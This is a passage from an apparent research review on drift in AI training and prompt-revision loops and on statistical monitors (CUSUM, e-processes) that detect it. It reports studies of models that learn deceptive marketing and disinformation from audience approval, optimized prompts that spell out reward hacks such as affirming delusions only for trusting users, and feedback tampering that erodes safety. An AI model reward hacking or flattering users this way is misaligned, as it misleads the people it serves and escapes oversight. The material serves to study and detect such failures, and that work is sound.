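Some self-training systems haven't shown a decline. The accuracy of the image-reasoning model in *MM-Zero* (2026) was still rising in round 5. For geospatial reasoning, *RemoteZero* (2026) reports an increase from 63.2% in round 1 to 71.3% in round 6, with the gains leveling off. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), the model's own labels became more accurate over three rounds even as the selected problems got harder, the opposite of the *R-Zero* result. The search agents in *Dr. Zero* (2026) gained little or nothing after round 2. So decline isn't inevitable within a few rounds, but *R-Zero*'s 4-billion-parameter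 model also showed no decline until round 4.

### Training on an audience's approval

Training can change a model's behavior as well as its accuracy. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Llama, to win approval when selling electronics, campaigning for political candidates and posting about the news.

For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 people with different biographies, who chose the message they preferred, and the model trained on the winner. A second method also trained it to predict what the audience members thought. The models had instructions to stay truthful, but the audience saw only the messages, not the product description or article, so a false claim could win votes without any penalty.

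In one example, the original model's advertisement for a watch case didn't mention the material. After training with the second method, the model advertised "soft and flexible silicone", which wasn't in the product description. In a post about a bombing, "at least 78" deaths became 80.

El and Zou had GPT-4o count harmful messages before and after training. With the second method, the rates were:

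| Behavior | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Election disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Disinformation in news posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Encouraging unsafe behavior | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, but the headline figures make the effect look stronger and more consistent than it is. The reported 188.6% rise in disinformation is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8%, while Llama's rate fell. The abstract pairs a 6.3% sales gain with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but they come from different training methods. The 14.0% rise could easily be noise, since two of the three measurements taken before training matched two of the three taken afterward.

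The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies. Populist rhetoric rose by an average of 19.3% and product misrepresentation by 18.0%, but election disinformation didn't change on average and unsafe encouragement fell by 5.7%. The rise in populist rhetoric is the most consistent result, but whether it counts as harm is partly a political judgment.

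Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). El and Zou acknowledge that training on real people's feedback might produce less deception, because people can use outside knowledge to penalize invented claims.

Each model received only one pass of training, so the experiment can't show whether further rounds would make the behavior worse. Checking the output against the original product description would have caught the invented silicone after that pass.

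## Does prompt optimization leave a readable record of drift?

Prompt optimization stores its changes as text, so an evaluator can read every version and see what each rewrite added or removed, whereas nobody can read the changes self-training makes to a model's weights line by line. The text often describes reward hacking in plain English. It is a less reliable guide to why a model behaves as it does, because harmless-looking words can have large effects and a serious fault can go unnoticed for many rounds even though it is visible in the text.

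### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, keeps a pool of prompts and repeatedly tries to improve one of them. As Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe it, the process works like this:

1. The pool starts with one prompt, the seed. GEPA runs it on a set of validation problems and records its score on each.
2. GEPA picks a prompt from the pool and runs it on a small batch of training problems.
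3. An optimizer model reads the prompt, the answers and reasoning it produced, the scores, and any written feedback, such as error messages. It diagnoses what went wrong and rewrites the prompt.
4. GEPA runs the new prompt on the same batch and discards it if the score hasn't improved.
5. Otherwise, GEPA adds the new prompt to the pool, records which prompt it came from, and scores it on all the validation problems.
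6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the budget runs out. GEPA then returns the prompt with the highest average validation score.

In step 2, GEPA chooses among prompts that have the top score on at least one validation problem, favoring those that lead on many. With this method, it raised the average test score by 12.4 points on four tasks with the small model Qwen3 8B, compared with 6.1 points when it always revised the prompt with the best average score.

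Step 4 is a step check because it compares a rewrite with its parent prompt. The final choice works more like an origin check, since the seed prompt is still in the pool and wins if no rewrite has a higher validation score. Both use the proxy score, so neither can detect reward hacking.

GEPA usually improves test scores. Over six tasks, it raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average from 53.0 to 65.2. But keeping the starting prompt in the candidate pool doesn't guarantee that the final prompt will do at least as well on new problems. A variant of GEPA that merges prompts from different branches lowered Qwen3 8B's test score for instruction following from 36.9 to 28.2.

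### Prompts that spell out the exploit

If a flawed reward pays for cheating, the optimizer has to get the model to cheat by changing its instructions. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, tested whether those instructions would reveal the trick. They ran GEPA in three environments with deliberately flawed rewards:

| Environment | Task | What the reward encouraged |
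|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions, half of which include a hint toward a wrong answer | Following the hint whenever there is one |
| Targeted Sycophancy | Reply to simulated users who ask about false or speculative ideas | Confirming delusions, but only for users who trust AI uncritically |
| Word Chain | Link words into a chain, such as rock, roll, dice, and then criticize the result | Hiding flaws, because the model that grades the chain also reads the criticism |

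They also trained models on the same rewards with reinforcement learning. They then looked for mentions of the hack in those models' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, and in the prompts optimized by GEPA. Most of the prompts that caused frequent hacking described the hack, and they did so more consistently than the chains of thought of trained models that hacked at similar rates.

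This comparison probably favors prompts because Biddulph and Carroll chose tasks in which a model can hack without reasoning about it first. In coding tasks, where hacking takes planning, the chain of thought usually reveals the hack.

One optimized prompt for Targeted Sycophancy divided users into skeptics, who consult professionals or check facts, and believers, who follow advice "without review". The prompt instructed the model to dismiss a skeptic's suspicion as a delusion, a stress reaction or a cognitive error, and to confirm a believer's suspicion as "objectively true". Anyone reviewing this prompt could see the problem, whereas the models trained by reinforcement learning very rarely mentioned in their reasoning that they treated trusting users differently.

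Biddulph and Carroll then had a model delete only the passages that described the hack, a step they call sanitizing. The hacking rate and the proxy score generally fell, while the true score rose. This is good evidence that the deleted passages were causing much of the hacking, since removing useful advice would probably have lowered both scores.

Optimized prompts can be long, so the researchers also developed an automatic way to delete text that doesn't contribute to the reward. In the sycophancy example, it removed distracting rules about bold type and headings. It also removed the line that called a believer's suspicion objectively true, presumably because other lines were enough to produce the same behavior. That line was some of the clearest evidence of the exploit, so evaluators who use a shortened prompt should also read the full one.

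Biddulph and Carroll sanitized the shortened prompt to illustrate the two methods together. Little remained except instructions to cite a lack of scientific evidence, explain the user's worry through psychology, and give professional-sounding advice such as seeking therapy. The prompt no longer told the model to treat some users differently from others. But a model that gave everyone this answer would also dismiss a well-founded worry, so a sanitized prompt still needs testing.

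A readable prompt is also an incomplete guide to what a model would learn from training on the same reward. In two of the three environments, no prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did. The gap narrowed when GEPA was given examples from a trained model, even without that model's reasoning. Some learned strategies may be hard to put into words.

### Effects that the words do not state

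The main weakness of a readable record is that a prompt may change the model's behavior in ways its words do not mention. In a few cases, sanitizing removed the description of the hack but left phrases that still caused some hacking. Some hints in the multiple-choice task were fake Python scripts that appeared to grade the answer. When the prompt described the model as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script", the model copied the script's answer more often. In the sycophancy task, a request for jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID" tended to make the model support delusions with pseudoscience.

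Hacking still fell in these cases, though not to zero. Biddulph and Carroll think a careful person could probably spot such phrases and work out whether they matter. That seems plausible for "grading script", which at least points toward the exploit.

An experiment by Agrawal and colleagues makes it seem less plausible that prompt optimization leaves a readable record of drift. They reversed the reward of GEPA, a prompt optimizer, so that it searched for prompts that made a model do worse. The prompts still had to contain everything needed for the task and couldn't contradict it. The winning prompt added trivia, such as that honey never spoils and that dolphins sleep with one eye open. With this prompt, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 76% to 10%.

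The model had begun to end most of its answers with the placeholder from the formatting instructions instead of a number. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the combination of the trivia and the strict formatting rule caused this. A reviewer might well delete the trivia as pointless, but would be unlikely to guess that it had lowered the score by 66 points. Since the optimizer was searching for harmful text, the result doesn't show how often ordinary optimization produces such text by accident.

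A hack can also be missing from the log because the model was already doing it before optimization. In an early version of Word Chain, the model often skipped the self-criticism even with the seed prompt, so the optimizer didn't need to add an instruction to skip it. Biddulph and Carroll fixed the problem by requiring as many objections to each link as possible. An evaluator should therefore measure how often the model hacks with the seed prompt before looking for hacks in later prompts.

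Optimizers other than GEPA can produce random-looking strings that steer a model, which would make the log useless to a reader. Biddulph and Carroll don't expect GEPA to do this unless someone trains the optimizer model to write that way.

### A fault that every version kept

A readable log helps only if the reader recognizes the problem. In *Reflection in the Dark*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2026) ran GEPA on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, starting from GEPA's official seed prompt. The seed asked for the final answer first and the step-by-step solution second. Because a language model writes in order, it had to give its answer before working through the problem.

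With this seed, the small model Qwen3-4B solved 23.81% of the test problems. When Liu and colleagues edited the seed by hand to put the solution before the answer, the model solved 85.59%. GEPA never made that change, and accuracy fell to 13.50% after optimization.

The published log shows that by round 4, GEPA had instead added advice to the prompt about round trips, discounts, percentages and checking arithmetic. Every rewrite it accepted in ten rounds kept the answer first. Liu and colleagues classified the causes that the optimizer models gave for the failures, and the order of the two fields was not among them.

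Accuracy on new problems fell while the proxy, the best validation score, rose from 26% to 38%. The validation set had only 50 problems, but chance probably doesn't explain the whole difference. A prompt with a true accuracy of 13.5% would solve about 7 of the 50 on average, and this one solved 19. Either something about the validation problems suited this prompt, or the log and the test score come from different runs.

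GEPA's check on each rewrite was noisier still, because it used batches of eight problems. If results on each problem were independent, a prompt with 13.5% accuracy would outscore one with 23.8% accuracy in about one batch out of five.

The drop may not be typical. With GPT-4o-mini as the optimizer model, accuracy ended at 23.43%, almost where it started. But neither optimizer model found the real fault, and GEPA also failed to recover from a minimal seed that asked only for an answer, where accuracy rose only from 20.67% to 21.68%. Starting from the corrected seed, GEPA raised accuracy slightly, to 86.53%.

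Comparing each version's text with the seed would not have revealed this fault, because the seed already had it. A hidden test would have shown that something was wrong, and trying the seed with small format changes could have identified the fault.

Liu and colleagues argue that GEPA's log is inadequate because it shows what changed but not why. Their alternative, VISTA, labels each rewrite with the problem it is supposed to fix and tests several such guesses at once. It reached 87.57% accuracy from the faulty seed. However, they gave VISTA a list of common faults, and the first item was an answer that comes before the reasoning. When VISTA generated its own guesses instead, accuracy was only 22.97%. The experiment is therefore better evidence for checking prompts against a list of known faults than for labeling edits, although labels would help a reader notice an optimizer alternating between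 two ideas.

A stronger model can hide a fault like this. When Liu and colleagues optimized the same seed with GPT-4.1-mini and then gave the resulting prompt to Qwen3-4B, accuracy was 22.74%. Transfer in the other direction worked better for Agrawal and colleagues, whose prompts optimized with Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9 points. The same prompt can thus behave very differently when the model changes, and a log of prompts alone would not show this.

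An optimizer given only failures can also damage instructions that were working. *Contrastive Reflection for Iterative Prompt Optimization* (2026) proposes adding similar problems that the prompt already handles, to help the optimizer preserve what works. One repair of this kind raised accuracy from 51.4% to 60.4% on unseen questions that require facts from several documents. Because this is a net gain, the new prompt could still fail some questions that the old one answered correctly.

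### Corrupted feedback affects later rounds

Each rewrite builds on an earlier prompt, so false feedback in one round can affect every later version. *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* (Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when someone tampers with the optimization process without changing the model's weights.

Harmful requests in the training data did little damage when the score was a helpfulness rating that also seemed to favor safe answers. The prompts even made the model slightly more cautious. Corrupted feedback, by contrast, made the model far more willing to comply with harmful requests.

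The optimized prompts also became less safe when nobody had tampered with the scores, if the training requests were harmful and the score measured usefulness or correctness more separately from safety. This resembles the erosion that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe, because the score did not reward keeping the safeguard.

The resulting drift was readable, and some of the worst prompts openly told the model to put compliance ahead of safety. The cause was harder to see, because a reader can't tell from a number alone that someone has altered it. A useful log therefore has to include the feedback and its source as well as the prompts. Zhao and colleagues also suggest comparing several independent scores and investigating large disagreements, but they did not test this. They did find that clearly marking where user text begins and ends reduced the harm from false feedback hidden in that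 text, with no loss of helpfulness.

As with code security, counting the steps that made things worse was a poor guide to the total change. Harmful compliance rose in about 59% of the rounds in the runs with directly corrupted feedback, but it also rose in 49% of the rounds in a run that never became worse than its starting point.

### A long context lost in one rewrite

Optimizers can also maintain notes in an agent's context, the text that a model reads before it acts. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a sudden loss of such notes on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use simulated apps such as email. A model rewrote all the notes at each step. By step 60, they had grown to 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite reduced them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the agent achieved without notes.

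Zhang and colleagues call this context collapse. It is a single case, but it shows that a long record of small improvements can disappear in one step. A length check would have caught the loss of more than 99% of the text, and a saved copy of the notes from step 60 would have made the loss easy to reverse.

Judging drift by prompt length alone would cause false alarms, because shorter prompts can be better. Agrawal and colleagues found that GEPA's prompts performed better than those of a competing optimizer that adds worked examples, and were up to 9.2 times shorter. A large cut is a reason to retest the prompt, but only a fall in the true objective shows that the cut did harm.

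To prevent collapse, Zhang and colleagues store the notes as separate items, each with an identifier and a count of how often it helped or hurt. A model proposes small additions, and ordinary software merges them into the list and removes duplicates. This system raised the average AppWorld score from 42.4% to 57.2% without access to correct answers. With them, it reached 59.4%, compared with 46.4% for GEPA.

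Keeping items separate in the log also lets an evaluator trace or delete one without touching the others, but it doesn't keep out false lessons. When the system updated its notes without correct answers to learn from, accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3% on a financial labeling task and rose from 67.5% to 78.5% on a financial calculation task.

### Tracing an instruction through the log

If the log contains each version's text, parent and scores, an evaluator can compare any version with the seed and see everything the optimizer has added or deleted along the way. Parents matter because the versions form a tree. In the GSM8K log, for example, the prompt from round 10 came from round 8, so comparing it with the one from round 9 would mix changes from two branches.

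The evaluator can find the edit that introduced an instruction by tracing a prompt's parents back until the instruction disappears. In the GSM8K log, a rule against writing an unfinished sum such as "20 + 18 + 54" in the answer field first appears in round 4. This rule might have lowered accuracy, because the answer field came first and writing a sum there was the model's only chance to show working before its final answer. The evaluator could delete the rule from the round 4 prompt and run both versions on the same hidden test problems. The difference in accuracy would estimate the rule's effect in that prompt.

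Removing one passage at a time can miss a cause. If two passages are each enough to produce an exploit, deleting either one leaves the exploit in place, and the evaluator might wrongly conclude that neither contributes. Deleting both would reveal their effect, as would adding each one separately to the seed. Two passages can also cause harm only in combination, as the trivia and the formatting rule seem to. Deleting either might restore the accuracy, but that wouldn't show that the deleted passage is harmful in other prompts.

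If an evaluator notices bad behavior but doesn't know which instruction to suspect, they can test the version halfway between the seed and the final prompt, then keep halving the part of the branch where the behavior must have begun. For a branch with 64 rewrites, this takes about six tests instead of 64, if the behavior persists once it appears. Each test needs far more than eight problems, because one noisy result can send the search into the wrong half.

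## How can many small changes be added up into an alarm?

A log of revisions can give a harm score for every step, and many small scores can add up to strong evidence of drift even when none stands out. Statisticians have worked on this problem since the 1950s, when they wanted to detect factory processes slowly going out of adjustment. Their tests also work on revision chains, but the published error rates depend on assumptions that revision loops often violate.

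### Step and origin checks in numbers

Suppose each revision does 0.5 units of harm on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1 unit, so some revisions improve the work. If the changes are independent and normally distributed, a check that fires when a single revision does more than 3 units of harm has a 0.0062 probability of firing at any given step. It takes about 160 steps on average to fire, and by then the revisions have done about 80 units of harm in total.

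Making the step check more sensitive isn't much of a solution. With a threshold of 2 units, it would catch the drift in about 15 steps, but it would also fire about once every 44 steps on a chain with no drift, compared with about once every 740 steps at 3 units.

An origin check measures the total change instead. After n steps, the total averages 0.5n units, with a standard deviation of only √n because random ups and downs partly cancel out. The average total therefore reaches three standard deviations when 0.5n = 3√n, at step 36.

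The origin check is much faster if the only noise is in the measurement. Suppose every revision does exactly 0.5 units of harm, and each reading of the total loss has an error with a standard deviation of 1 unit. The error doesn't grow as the chain gets longer, so by step 6 the average reading is 3 units, or three standard deviations. A step check gains nothing from this, because it subtracts one noisy reading from another. The error in the difference has a standard deviation of about 1.4 units, nearly three times the harm done by one revision.

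These calculations test whether a chain tends to get worse, not whether the user would still accept the result. If the user's limit is a total loss of 10 units and the measurements are accurate, an origin check should raise an alarm whenever the loss passes 10. On average that happens around step 20, well before the total reaches three standard deviations.

### The cumulative sum test

The total since the origin is a poor signal when drift starts late, because it includes all the random variation from before the drift. If the drift in the example began after step 100, the average total wouldn't reach three standard deviations until about step 181.

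E. S. Page published a solution in 1954, the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM. As Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains, it keeps a running sum S of the harmful changes, with two adjustments:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + change − k)

The alarm goes off when S rises above a limit h. Subtracting k at each step pulls the sum down when there is no drift, so it doesn't keep growing. Resetting negative sums to zero stops a long run of good revisions from hiding later harm. The best choice of k is half the average change the test is meant to detect, which is 0.25 in this example.

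Bourazas works through a simulated series of 20 changes that closely resembles the example. The average change is zero for the first ten steps and then rises to about 0.45 standard deviations. The first 16 steps, with k = 0.25, are:

| Step | Change | S | Step | Change | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.34 | 1.09 | 9 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 1.29 | 10 | 1.05 | 1.57 |
| 3 | −0.13 | 0.90 | 11 | 2.09 | 3.40 |
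| 4 | −0.94 | 0.00 | 12 | 0.99 | 4.14 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 13 | 2.90 | 6.79 |
| 6 | −0.91 | 0.00 | 14 | −0.16 | 6.38 |
| 7 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 15 | 1.84 | 7.97 |
| 8 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 16 | 2.62 | 10.34 |

At step 4, the calculation is 0.90 − 0.94 − 0.25 = −0.29, so the sum resets to zero. At step 13, it is 4.14 + 2.90 − 0.25 = 6.79. With h = 8, the alarm goes off at step 16, although no single change reached 3. The sum was last zero at step 7, so the estimated start of the drift is step 8. The drift actually began at step 11, but a reviewer can still use the estimate to know roughly where to look.

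This alarm came unusually quickly, because the ten changes after the shift happened to average 1.38 instead of 0.45. Published tables give the average waits over many chains. The cumulative sum figures below come from the statistical software company SAS, with k = 0.25:

| Test | Average steps to a false alarm | Average steps to detect a drift of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Step check at 3 units | 741 | 161 |
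| Cumulative sum, h = 4 | 77 | 13 |
| Cumulative sum, h = 8 | 737 | 29 |
| Cumulative sum, h = 10 | 2,072 | 37 |

With h = 8, the cumulative sum gives false alarms about as rarely as the step check but detects the drift more than five times as fast. Raising h to 10 nearly triples the wait for a false alarm and delays detection by only eight steps.

Because drift may begin with the first revision, the sum can start at h/2 instead of zero to detect it sooner. *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, from a statistics textbook, gives figures for a test with k = 0.5 and h = 5 that detects changes in both directions. The head start cuts the average wait to detect a drift of 0.5 from 38 steps to 29, while the wait for a false alarm falls only from 465 to 430. Even 29 steps is too long for many revision loops, which often stop after five or ten.

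The cumulative sum can't replace an origin check, because it responds slowly to drift smaller than k. With k = 0.25 and h = 8, an approximation that Bourazas gives puts the average wait for an alarm at about 264 steps when the drift is 0.1 units a step. By then the chain has lost about 26 units. A limit of 10 units on the total loss would stop the same chain at around step 100. Adding up step scores also can't recover harm that the scores missed. If a scanner detects no harm when a revision deletes a safeguard, the deletion adds nothing to the sum.

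The reset can also cause unwanted alarms. A chain that improves by 20 units and then loses 10 may set off the alarm, although its latest version is still better than the origin. The alarm is still useful for finding the best version, but it isn't evidence that the chain has broken the original requirements.

### A single jump needs its own threshold

The cumulative sum can miss one large failure. Suppose a chain has no drift except for a single revision that does 5 units of harm on average. A check that flags any single step above 3 units catches it about 98% of the time. The cumulative sum, starting from zero, rises to only about 4.75, which is below its limit of 8. It then falls by an average of 0.25 a step, so it is back to about zero after 19 more steps. This is a serious weakness for document editing, where Laban and colleagues found that rare, large failures caused most of the damage.

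If the harm continues at a high level, both tests catch it quickly. The textbook compares a simple threshold of three standard deviations with the same two-directional cumulative sum:

| Average change at every step, in standard deviations | Steps to detect, simple threshold | Steps to detect, cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

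The simple threshold is faster only for changes of about three standard deviations or more, so inspectors often run both tests together, according to the textbook. This causes more false alarms. If each test gives one about every 740 steps, the pair could give one as often as every 370. Raising the simple threshold to 3.5 and h to 10 would increase the time between the pair's false alarms to about 1,400 steps or more, but would delay detection of the slow drift by eight steps.

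### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

Many evaluations use a significance test, which raises an alarm if a result at least as bad as the one observed would occur less than 5% of the time without drift. The false-alarm rate is 5% for one test, but the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 independent tests is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Successive looks at the same growing chain overlap, so 20 of them would produce a false alarm less often than that. But the risk keeps rising as long as the evaluator keeps looking. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, measured this risk for a common way of monitoring a model judge, which is to repeat a significance test on recent scores every time a new score arrives. The test gave a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed. In another experiment, 16 of the test's 60 detections came before the change had happened.

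The standard Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of looks. With twenty looks, each is tested at the 0.25% level, which keeps the overall risk of a false alarm below 5%. However, the evaluator has to know the number of looks in advance, and each look becomes less sensitive. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) found this trade-off in 30 days of simulated daily monitoring, where the correction cut false alarms for three statistical detectors but made them worse at finding real drift.

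A loop that keeps every revision with a higher score has the same problem. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested this with small Qwen models. Another model repeatedly edited their prompts, and the loop used the same 40 test questions to decide whether to keep each edit. When no real improvement was available, the loop still accepted 13 to 21 useless or harmful edits per run. The weakest model's accuracy fell by 4.9 percentage points.

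### E-values allow any number of looks

An e-value is a measure of evidence that stays valid however often someone looks. As *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) defines it, an e-value is never negative, and its average is at most 1 if there is no drift, given everything observed so far. Multiplying the e-values from successive observations gives an e-process. Ville's inequality, named after the mathematician Jean Ville, limits how often that product can become large by chance:

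probability that the e-process ever reaches 1/α ≤ α

For a false-alarm risk of 5%, the evaluator sets α to 0.05 and sounds the alarm at 20. This works for the same reason that a gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. Fair bets keep the gambler's average wealth at $1, but if the chance were higher than 5%, they could stop at $20 and average more than $1.

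To use this on a chain of prompts, an evaluator can run the original and the latest prompt on the same hidden test questions and ignore those that both get right or both get wrong. If the latest prompt is no worse, the original has at most a 50% chance of being the correct one on each remaining question. The evaluator starts with 1 unit and, on each of these questions, bets half of their current wealth that the original is correct. A win multiplies their wealth by 1.5, and a loss multiplies it by 0.5.

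Seven straight wins for the original bring the total to 17.1, and an eighth brings it to 25.6, which sets off the alarm. If the original loses once, it needs ten wins. The evaluator can check after every question and stop at any time without raising the risk of a false alarm above 5%.

ZayxShawn uses the same bet in the other direction, to decide whether a new prompt is better than the current one. In runs where only one proposed edit was a real improvement, the usual rule of keeping any edit that scores higher produced 30 to 42% false acceptances. The betting rule accepted the real improvement and made no false acceptances in five runs for each model.

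This caution makes small changes hard to detect. If each of the 40 questions counts once, the betting rule would reject an edit that fixes seven of them and breaks none, a gain of 17.5 percentage points. Used as a drift alarm, the rule would miss a loss of the same size. More questions or a better betting strategy would help, but no test can get strong evidence from a few answers.

The 5% guarantee also applies to each edit separately, so a loop that tests 100 useless edits could accept up to five on average. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) limits the total risk by giving each new edit a smaller share of one error budget. If the shares shrink fast, the test becomes very strict for later edits. For example, if the first edit gets 2.5% and each later edit gets half the share of the one before, the tenth needs 25 straight wins instead of eight. ZayxShawn tried a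 related correction and found that it sometimes rejected the real improvement.

An e-process can also be slow to raise an alarm when drift starts late. For example, ten wins and ten losses reduce the evaluator's wealth to about 0.056, and the original then needs 15 straight wins to set off the alarm. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes e-detectors, which start a new bet at every step. In the cumulative sum version, the alarm depends on the most successful bet, so losses from before the drift don't delay it.

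The guarantee is weaker, however, because an alarm threshold of 20 now means that the average wait for a false alarm is at least 20 steps, not that the chance of ever having one is at most 5%. Over a 100-step chain, the same threshold would give very different results under the two guarantees.

### Assumptions that revision loops break

The published waiting times for the cumulative sum assume that steps are independent, but each revision starts from the last one. Bourazas shows that a test designed to give a false alarm every 200 steps gives one every 38 steps if neighboring values have a correlation of 0.5, and every 743 steps if the correlation is −0.5. Positive correlation is likely if a model repeats the same mistake for several rounds. Measurement error can cause negative correlation, because overrating one version makes the step into it look too good and the next step look too bad.

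*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) includes interactive editing among the uses in which a model's outputs depend on their history. E-values can handle this dependence better than methods that assume independence, because they only require each bet to be fair given everything seen so far.

A loop that learns from the test questions can break that condition too. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) describes a way to reuse one set of questions that is valid only if the model proposing the changes learns nothing from them except whether each change passed. GEPA wouldn't meet this requirement, because it uses its scores on individual validation problems to choose which prompt to revise.

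Judge bias is worse because no alarm limit can correct it. If a judge underestimates the harm by 0.5 units at every step, the measured drift in the example averages zero. The cumulative sum and an e-process that uses the same scores then both behave as if the chain were not drifting.

Li handles a judge that changes over time by having it regularly score a fixed set of examples that people have already scored. The examples never change, so only a change in the judge can alter the gap between its scores and the human scores. With an e-process tracking that gap, Li detected a switch to a newer judge model in all 60 runs. A carefully calibrated Page–Hinkley test, a close relative of the cumulative sum, detected it only 8% of the time. But the fixed examples wouldn't reveal reward hacking against an unchanged judge, because it would score them as before even if the loop had learned to write text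 that the judge overrates.

A single score can also hide a broken constraint. If a plan gains 2 points for novelty and loses 2 for exceeding its budget, the total doesn't change. Li found that an e-process covering all topics never detected a mild decline within one topic, while separate e-processes for each topic did.

Separate tests need stricter alarm thresholds because each one adds a risk of a false alarm. With eight constraints and a total risk of 5%, each threshold rises from 20 to 160, so an alarm takes 13 straight wins instead of eight. Zhou and colleagues describe a similar trade-off, in which a narrow measure quickly detects the change it was designed for but may miss others. Their approach lets the monitor learn what to look for as data arrives. For a constraint that a program can check exactly, such as a minimum sample size, one violation is enough for an alarm.

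Statistical tests also need a reference for normal behavior. *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) shows that if each new score is compared with a moving window of recent ones, the alarm rate can fall back to its original level once the window contains only scores from after a sudden change. A moving window therefore has much the same weakness as a step check.

### How the tests perform on language models

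*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) tested an e-process on agents that solve problems in several steps. A model scores the work after each step, and the test compares how likely those scores are in failed runs and in successful ones. The alarm limit is based on the highest value the test reaches in each of a set of successful runs. Treating each run as one observation avoids assuming that its steps are independent.

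On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, they allowed a false-alarm rate of up to 40%:

| Alarm rule | Failed runs caught | False alarms on successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Model's score falls below 0.4 | 84% | 60% |
| E-process, limit based on Ville's inequality | 84% | 41% |
| E-process, limit from successful runs | 78% | 31% |

The limit based on Ville's inequality produced false alarms slightly more often than allowed, probably because the researchers had to estimate the probabilities in the e-process from data. Setting the limit from successful runs fixed this, but the method needed a few hundred labeled runs to work well. Even then, nearly a third of the successful runs set off an alarm, which would be far too many for a tool that stops work automatically. A stricter limit would reduce false alarms but catch fewer failures.

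A poor statistical model can also make a cumulative sum test very slow. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) used this kind of test to detect when a language model starts making things up. The version that assumed normal distributions took 41 tokens to raise the alarm, compared with a theoretical minimum of 1.3.

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) comes closest to testing a long revision chain. Three older or smaller models tracked changing quantities, such as warehouse stock, over 100 turns, with their own earlier answers kept in context. Their accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within roughly 20 turns, even when the questions didn't get harder, so there was no early period of stable accuracy to use as a baseline. As GPT-4o-mini's accuracy collapsed, the reasoning in its repeated attempts at the same question became slightly more alike.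 Agreement among its final answers fell from 0.79 to 0.64, but slowly and long after most of the accuracy was gone, so neither measure would have given an early warning.

Şenol then removed the collapse by giving the models the correct quantities at every turn, and made the questions harder partway through some conversations. A cumulative sum of the models' true accuracy detected only 6 of 18 changes for Llama 3 70B and 1 of 18 for Gemma 3 12B within 33 turns, partly because the monitor first averaged 20 turns and couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40. A version without this delay detected 14 of 18 for the Llama model, but also raised an alarm in 3 of 12 conversations with no scheduled change. When it tracked the coherence of the model's reasoning, which can be measured without knowing the correct answers, it detected only 5 of the 18.

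These tests are also limited because each right-or-wrong answer contains little information. At 80% accuracy, the standard deviation of a single answer is 0.4, so a fall to 60% is a change of 0.5 standard deviations, the same size as the drift in the worked example. In Şenol's simulations, accuracy had to fall by about 50 percentage points for the monitors to detect the change within 33 turns at least 80% of the time. Combining six conversations at each turn reduced the required fall to 20 points.

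## How should a test of a revision loop be designed?

A test of the whole loop has to establish which changes a user would refuse, because an alarm rule can't determine that. It also has to measure how well the rule works on the particular loop, which the rule's published error rates don't show. Suppose a researcher gives an agent a brief for a grant proposal, a budget of $400,000 divided into categories, and a list of constraints. The agent writes a full proposal and then revises it 20 times to raise its rating from a scoring model. *Assisting Research Proposal Writing with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar real loop, in which GPT revises proposals using feedback from AI scoring systems until they meet the desired standard.

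### Write down the limits before the first round

The evaluator should set the limits before seeing any results, because afterward it is tempting to decide that 170 participants is close enough to 200.

US rules for federal grants offer some ready-made limits. Under eCFR's *Revision of budget and program plans*, part of the online edition of federal regulations, a grant holder needs approval to change the project's objective or to cut the lead investigator's time by 25%. On larger grants, an agency can also restrict transfers between budget categories once they add up to more than 10% of the last approved budget. These rules apply after an award, but they work just as well for a proposal:

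| Constraint | Limit | Check on each version |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | At most $400,000 | Add up the itemized costs |
| Participants | At least 200 | Compare the number in the plan with the number the budget pays for |
| Lead investigator's time | Less than a 25% cut | Compare with the brief |
| Transfers between categories | At most $40,000 in total | Add up the increases since the original budget |
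| Privacy | No location data | Read the list of data to collect |
| Objective | Unchanged | Ask a fresh judge to compare it with the brief |

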